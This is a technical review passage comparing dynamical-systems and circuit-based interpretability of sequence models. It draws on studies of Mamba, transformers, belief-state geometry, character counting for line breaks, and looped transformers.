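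Each transformer layer has its own weights, so a vector moving through the layers isn't updated by the same map each time. The model also keeps vectors called keys and values for every earlier token, which attention can reread, so it doesn't have to compress the past into a state of fixed size. Al Mubasher and Awad note that a transformer generating text can still be interpreted as recurrent. Its state is then the stored keys and values, which grow in number with every token, so the model can't settle at a fixed point.

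Basins, saddles and the eigenvalues of a repeated map therefore have no direct counterpart in an ordinary transformer. Researchers can still study the geometry of its states and multiply the Jacobians of successive layers to see how a small change at one layer affects later ones, as they would across time steps in an RNN.

Mamba is closer to a classical recurrent network. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, give its update, which for one entry of a layer's state is

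$$h_t = e^{-a\Delta_t}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is one channel of the layer's input and $a$ is a positive constant. The layer computes $\Delta_t$ and $B_t$ from its whole input at that token, and $\Delta_t$ is always positive. The time constant is $1/(a\Delta_t)$, which requires no search or linearization to find. With $a = 1$, the layer keeps 99.9% of the stored value at a token where $\Delta_t$ is 0.001, and 0.7% where $\Delta_t$ is 5.

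If the same token repeats forever, each entry approaches a single value from any starting point. The layer's output then settles, which gives the next layer a constant input, and so on up the stack. A Mamba model with a constant input therefore has exactly one attractor, however many layers it has. (A model that generates text receives its own outputs as inputs, which closes a nonlinear loop and could allow more.)

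Mamba can still store a bit. A pulse can set $\Delta_t$ high and overwrite the state, while neutral tokens set $\Delta_t$ low and barely change the state. After 100 neutral tokens with $\Delta_t = 0.001$, about 90% of the value remains. But an error in the stored value decays only as fast as the value itself, whereas an attractor would remove the error and keep the bit. A list of fixed points would not show this behavior, so it is more useful to describe how each token changes the state.

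Some tools from control theory also apply to linear recurrences. *Controllability* concerns which states a system can reach through a sequence of inputs, and *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies it to a state-space language model.

### Circuits in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested whether circuit methods developed for transformers work on a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. In the task, one sentence introduced three people, the next described two of them giving something away, and the model had to name the third as the recipient. It was right about 96% of the time.

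They replaced one layer's input at one token with the input it would have had if a name were different. This replacement had the most effect at layers 0 and 39. They then searched for small sets of layers that could do the task when no other layer passed sentence-specific information between tokens. Layers 39 and 15 appeared in every set, but layer 0 appeared in only 18% of them. Further interventions suggested that layer 39 moves each name forward by one token before storing it. It does this with a short convolution, a weighted sum over the latest four tokens that each Mamba layer computes before its recurrence.

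The same component turned out to matter in a simpler task. In associative recall, a model reads pairs such as A 2, C 3, F 9, then sees C again and has to output 3. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models on lists of 32 pairs. They corrupted the relevant key, here the first C, then restored the second layer's original input at a single token. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for the widest models:

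| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

The attention model and Based, which combines short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, attach the key to its value in the first layer and look up that value in the second. Mamba already retrieves the answer in the first layer.

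Mamba failed to learn the task when Arora and colleagues removed its short convolution or shortened it to one token. Interventions inside the layer indicated that the convolution associates keys with values and the recurrence only retrieves them. An analysis of the recurrent state $h$ alone would therefore miss how the layer associates keys with values. A complete state vector for Mamba has to include the recent inputs that the convolution still uses, just as an LSTM's has to include the memory cell.

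These findings are causal, but a successful intervention doesn't prove that the circuit is the only one. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba's tendency to produce a large $\Delta_t$ at newlines and at the marker that opens a text. In Mamba-2, each group of channels, called a head, shares one $\Delta_t$. Jiang and Zhang selected the heads that respond specifically to the opening marker, about 5% of all heads in a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Silencing them damaged predictions just after the marker, and the model's score on a test of retrieving a fact from 1,024 tokens of text fell from 30 out of 30 to 0.

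Silencing another set of heads, chosen by a different rule, damaged the predictions at least as much, although the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. So a researcher who tried only one of the rules could easily have concluded that the heads it selected were the only circuit.

The result also casts doubt on the idea that these heads matter because they reset the memory at boundaries, using a large $\Delta_t$ to erase the old state. Changing the part of $\Delta_t$ that depends on the input raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. (An increase of one nat corresponds to dividing the correct token's probability by about 2.7.) Forgetting in general may still be important, because one version of the $\Delta_t$ intervention left a learned constant in place, so the heads kept forgetting at a fixed rate.

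### Geometry without a repeated map

A transformer and a recurrent network can represent the same quantities even though they compute them differently. One example is a belief state, the probability of each hidden state of a process given the symbols seen so far.

Suppose a process has two hidden states and switches between them with probability 0.05 at each step. One state emits A with probability 0.9 and B otherwise, and the other does the reverse. Starting from even odds, the belief in the first state is 0.9 after one A and 0.98 after two. If every symbol is A, it approaches 0.993, which is a fixed point of the belief update under that constant input. A recurrent network that predicts optimally has to carry out some version of this update in its hidden state. A transformer can instead recompute the belief at every token from all the symbols it has read.

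*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that trained transformers contain the beliefs. For a more complicated process, the theory predicts that the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern. A linear projection of the final residual stream closely resembled this pattern, and closer matches were associated with lower prediction error. This evidence is descriptive, because being able to read the beliefs from the state doesn't show that the model uses them.

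In the two-state example, the belief and the probability that the next symbol is A determine each other, so any accurate predictor must encode the belief in some form. In other processes, two beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. A recurrent network has to keep such beliefs distinct in its state, but a transformer could compute the difference later from the earlier symbols, which it can still access.

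Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, compared one-layer transformers with one-layer linear recurrent networks trained to predict one noisy variable of the Lorenz system, a continuous chaotic system with three variables. They trained about 25 networks of each architecture at each of four widths. By Takens's theorem, enough delayed readings of one variable can reconstruct the full state of a deterministic system, up to a smooth distortion.

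The recurrent networks gave better reconstructions of the two hidden variables even before training, and predicted slightly better after it. Their recurrence rotates the state, which moves successive inputs into different directions, much as a shift register moves them into different slots. The transformers started far behind but nearly caught up during training. Across networks, prediction quality correlated at 0.76 with how well a nonlinear decoder recovered the hidden variables. Ostrow and colleagues didn't intervene on the networks' states, so this evidence is also correlational, and it comes from a setting much simpler than language.

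### Counting characters in a language model

The most complete geometric account of a large transformer is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to estimate how many characters are on the current line, compare that with the line width, and check whether the next word fits.

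Averaging the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 produced points along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The curve resembles a line attractor, but no dynamics hold the state on it.

The model also combines rough estimates of the character count from several attention heads, instead of adding to a running total as an LSTM would. Each head attends to the last newline and estimates the count from the number of tokens since then, at about four characters per token, with a correction for long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Because attention can return to earlier text, errors don't have to build up from step to step.

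A curved code makes the comparison with the line width easier. As a simplified version, place count $i$ on a circle at angle $\theta i$ and width $k$ at angle $\theta k$. If an attention head rotates the count by $\theta\epsilon$, the inner product of the two vectors is

$$\cos\big(\theta(k - i - \epsilon)\big)$$

which peaks when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain. If the count and the width were single numbers, their product would just keep growing with the count. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the real curve in this way. Several heads use different offsets, which together give a finer estimate of the space left.

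Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a newline. In one prompt, replacing the count of 42 with other counts within that subspace changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also predicted a way to make the model err. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in some files of code changes, into ordinary text interfered with the counting heads and disrupted the newline prediction.

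The shape of the curve is a descriptive finding, but causal evidence supports its role in the newline decision. The account is incomplete because it doesn't explain how the model combines the lengths of several previous lines into one width, and it describes the choice of the next word only in terms of features.

### Looped transformers

Some newer transformers pass their vectors through the same block of layers many times before predicting a token. The prompt stays the same during these passes, so these models have a repeated map and a constant input. A time step is then one pass through the block rather than one position in the text.

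In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped language models for 128 loops on 256 maths problems. The state settled quickly in three of them, including the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting, though its developers had trained it with only four loops.

The layers within a block reach different fixed points. Suppose a block has one layer that halves a number and another that adds 3. The block's fixed point is 6, but the value after the first layer is 3, so the state alternates between 3 and 6 as the block repeats. The state is the same at the end of every pass, so this isn't a limit cycle of the repeated map.

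Real oscillations across loops were rare. Without a system prompt, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. With a long prompt describing the assistant's personality, 0.14% failed to, and the states of nearly all of those tokens followed orbits. These numbers depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye. Their test also labels a token as settled if its state stays close enough to its final direction, so it would miss small orbits.

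All three models that settled add the original prompt's vectors back in at every loop, which researchers call input injection. Ouro doesn't. For models that don't normalise the residual stream between layers, the update has the form

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e)$$

where $e$ is the prompt's representation and $R$ contains the nonlinear part. Three models that their developers had converted from ordinary transformers had eigenvalues of $A$ no larger than 0.52. This doesn't prove stability by itself, because the full Jacobian also includes the derivative of $R$. In one dimension, an $A$ of 0.5 and a slope of 0.7 in $R$ give 1.2, which is unstable.

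Blayney and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained small models with at most 16 loops, replacing $A$ with a single number $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.25$, the predictions and attention patterns stayed stable up to 128 loops. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond the training range. This shows that changing the architecture changes stability, and with it how the model behaves on longer runs, but it doesn't show how the model solves a maths problem.

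*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether the route to a fixed point matters. Normally, a token on its third loop reads the keys and values that earlier tokens had on their third loop. The test instead supplies the keys and values from those tokens' final loop. This barely changes Huginn's accuracy on maths problems but makes Ouro's collapse.

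Training affects which way a model behaves. Huang and colleagues trained models with five loops, passing gradients back through either all five or only the last two. Sharing the final keys and values raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 21% when gradients had passed through all five loops, and by at most 3% when they had passed through only the last two. They also found that tokens settle after different numbers of loops, and that this number is only weakly related to a token's position in the text.

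A fixed point plays a different part here from the one it has in a flip-flop. The flip-flop has several attractors for the same input, and they are its memories. If a looped model has one attractor for each prompt, reaching it only marks the end of the calculation, and what needs explaining is how its location depends on the prompt. Linearization helps with this. If $J$ is the Jacobian of the loop at the fixed point $h^*$, then

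$$\frac{dh^*}{de} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e}$$

Repeated looping amplifies the prompt's immediate effect along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by a factor of $1/(1-\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 0.5$, the factor is 2, and the effect comes within 10% of its final value after about four loops. For $\lambda = 0.9$, the factor is 10, and this takes about 22 loops. Additional loops can therefore still change the answer along the slow directions, where $\lambda$ is close to 1.

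### The two traditions side by side

The table compares how researchers usually practise each approach. Individual studies often mix them.

| | Dynamical analysis | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of explanation | Fixed points, slow directions, trajectories | Heads, units, features and the connections between them |
| Usual evidence | Geometry and linearization, sometimes with perturbations of the state | Interventions on components |
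| Inputs | Constant, or brief pulses | Particular prompts, compared with altered versions |
| Scale | Mostly tens to about a thousand units, with looped language models as a recent exception | Language models with billions of parameters, usually one behaviour at a time |
| Typical failure | Finding structure that the computation doesn't use, or missing important directions with little variance | Mistaking one effective set of components for the only one, or describing a simple computation as many small parts |

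Dynamical analysis has an advantage over circuit analysis when a network runs for a variable length of time. A looped model's eigenvalues can show whether it will stay stable or drift, which circuit tests on short prompts might miss. The description also doesn't depend on how the network divides work among its components, because changing coordinates leaves the eigenvalues at a fixed point unchanged. This could be useful for a model like Mamba-2, where two almost separate sets of heads have similar effects.

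Circuit analysis works better than fixed-point search when the input changes at every step and the task is one of thousands the model can do. The interventions on associative recall distinguished mechanisms that accuracy alone couldn't, and showed that an important part of Mamba's mechanism lies outside the recurrence. A fixed-point search on the same model would have found one attractor for each constant input, but would have revealed nothing about keys and values.

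The line-breaking study needed both features and geometry. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the model with probes and patching alone, and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They then identified character counts and line widths by examining features extracted automatically from the model's activity. But the features also divided one curve into ten overlapping pieces, which made the computation look more complicated than it was, a problem they call a "complexity tax". Describing the curve directly removed much of this added complexity, though they could do so only because they already knew which quantity varied along it.
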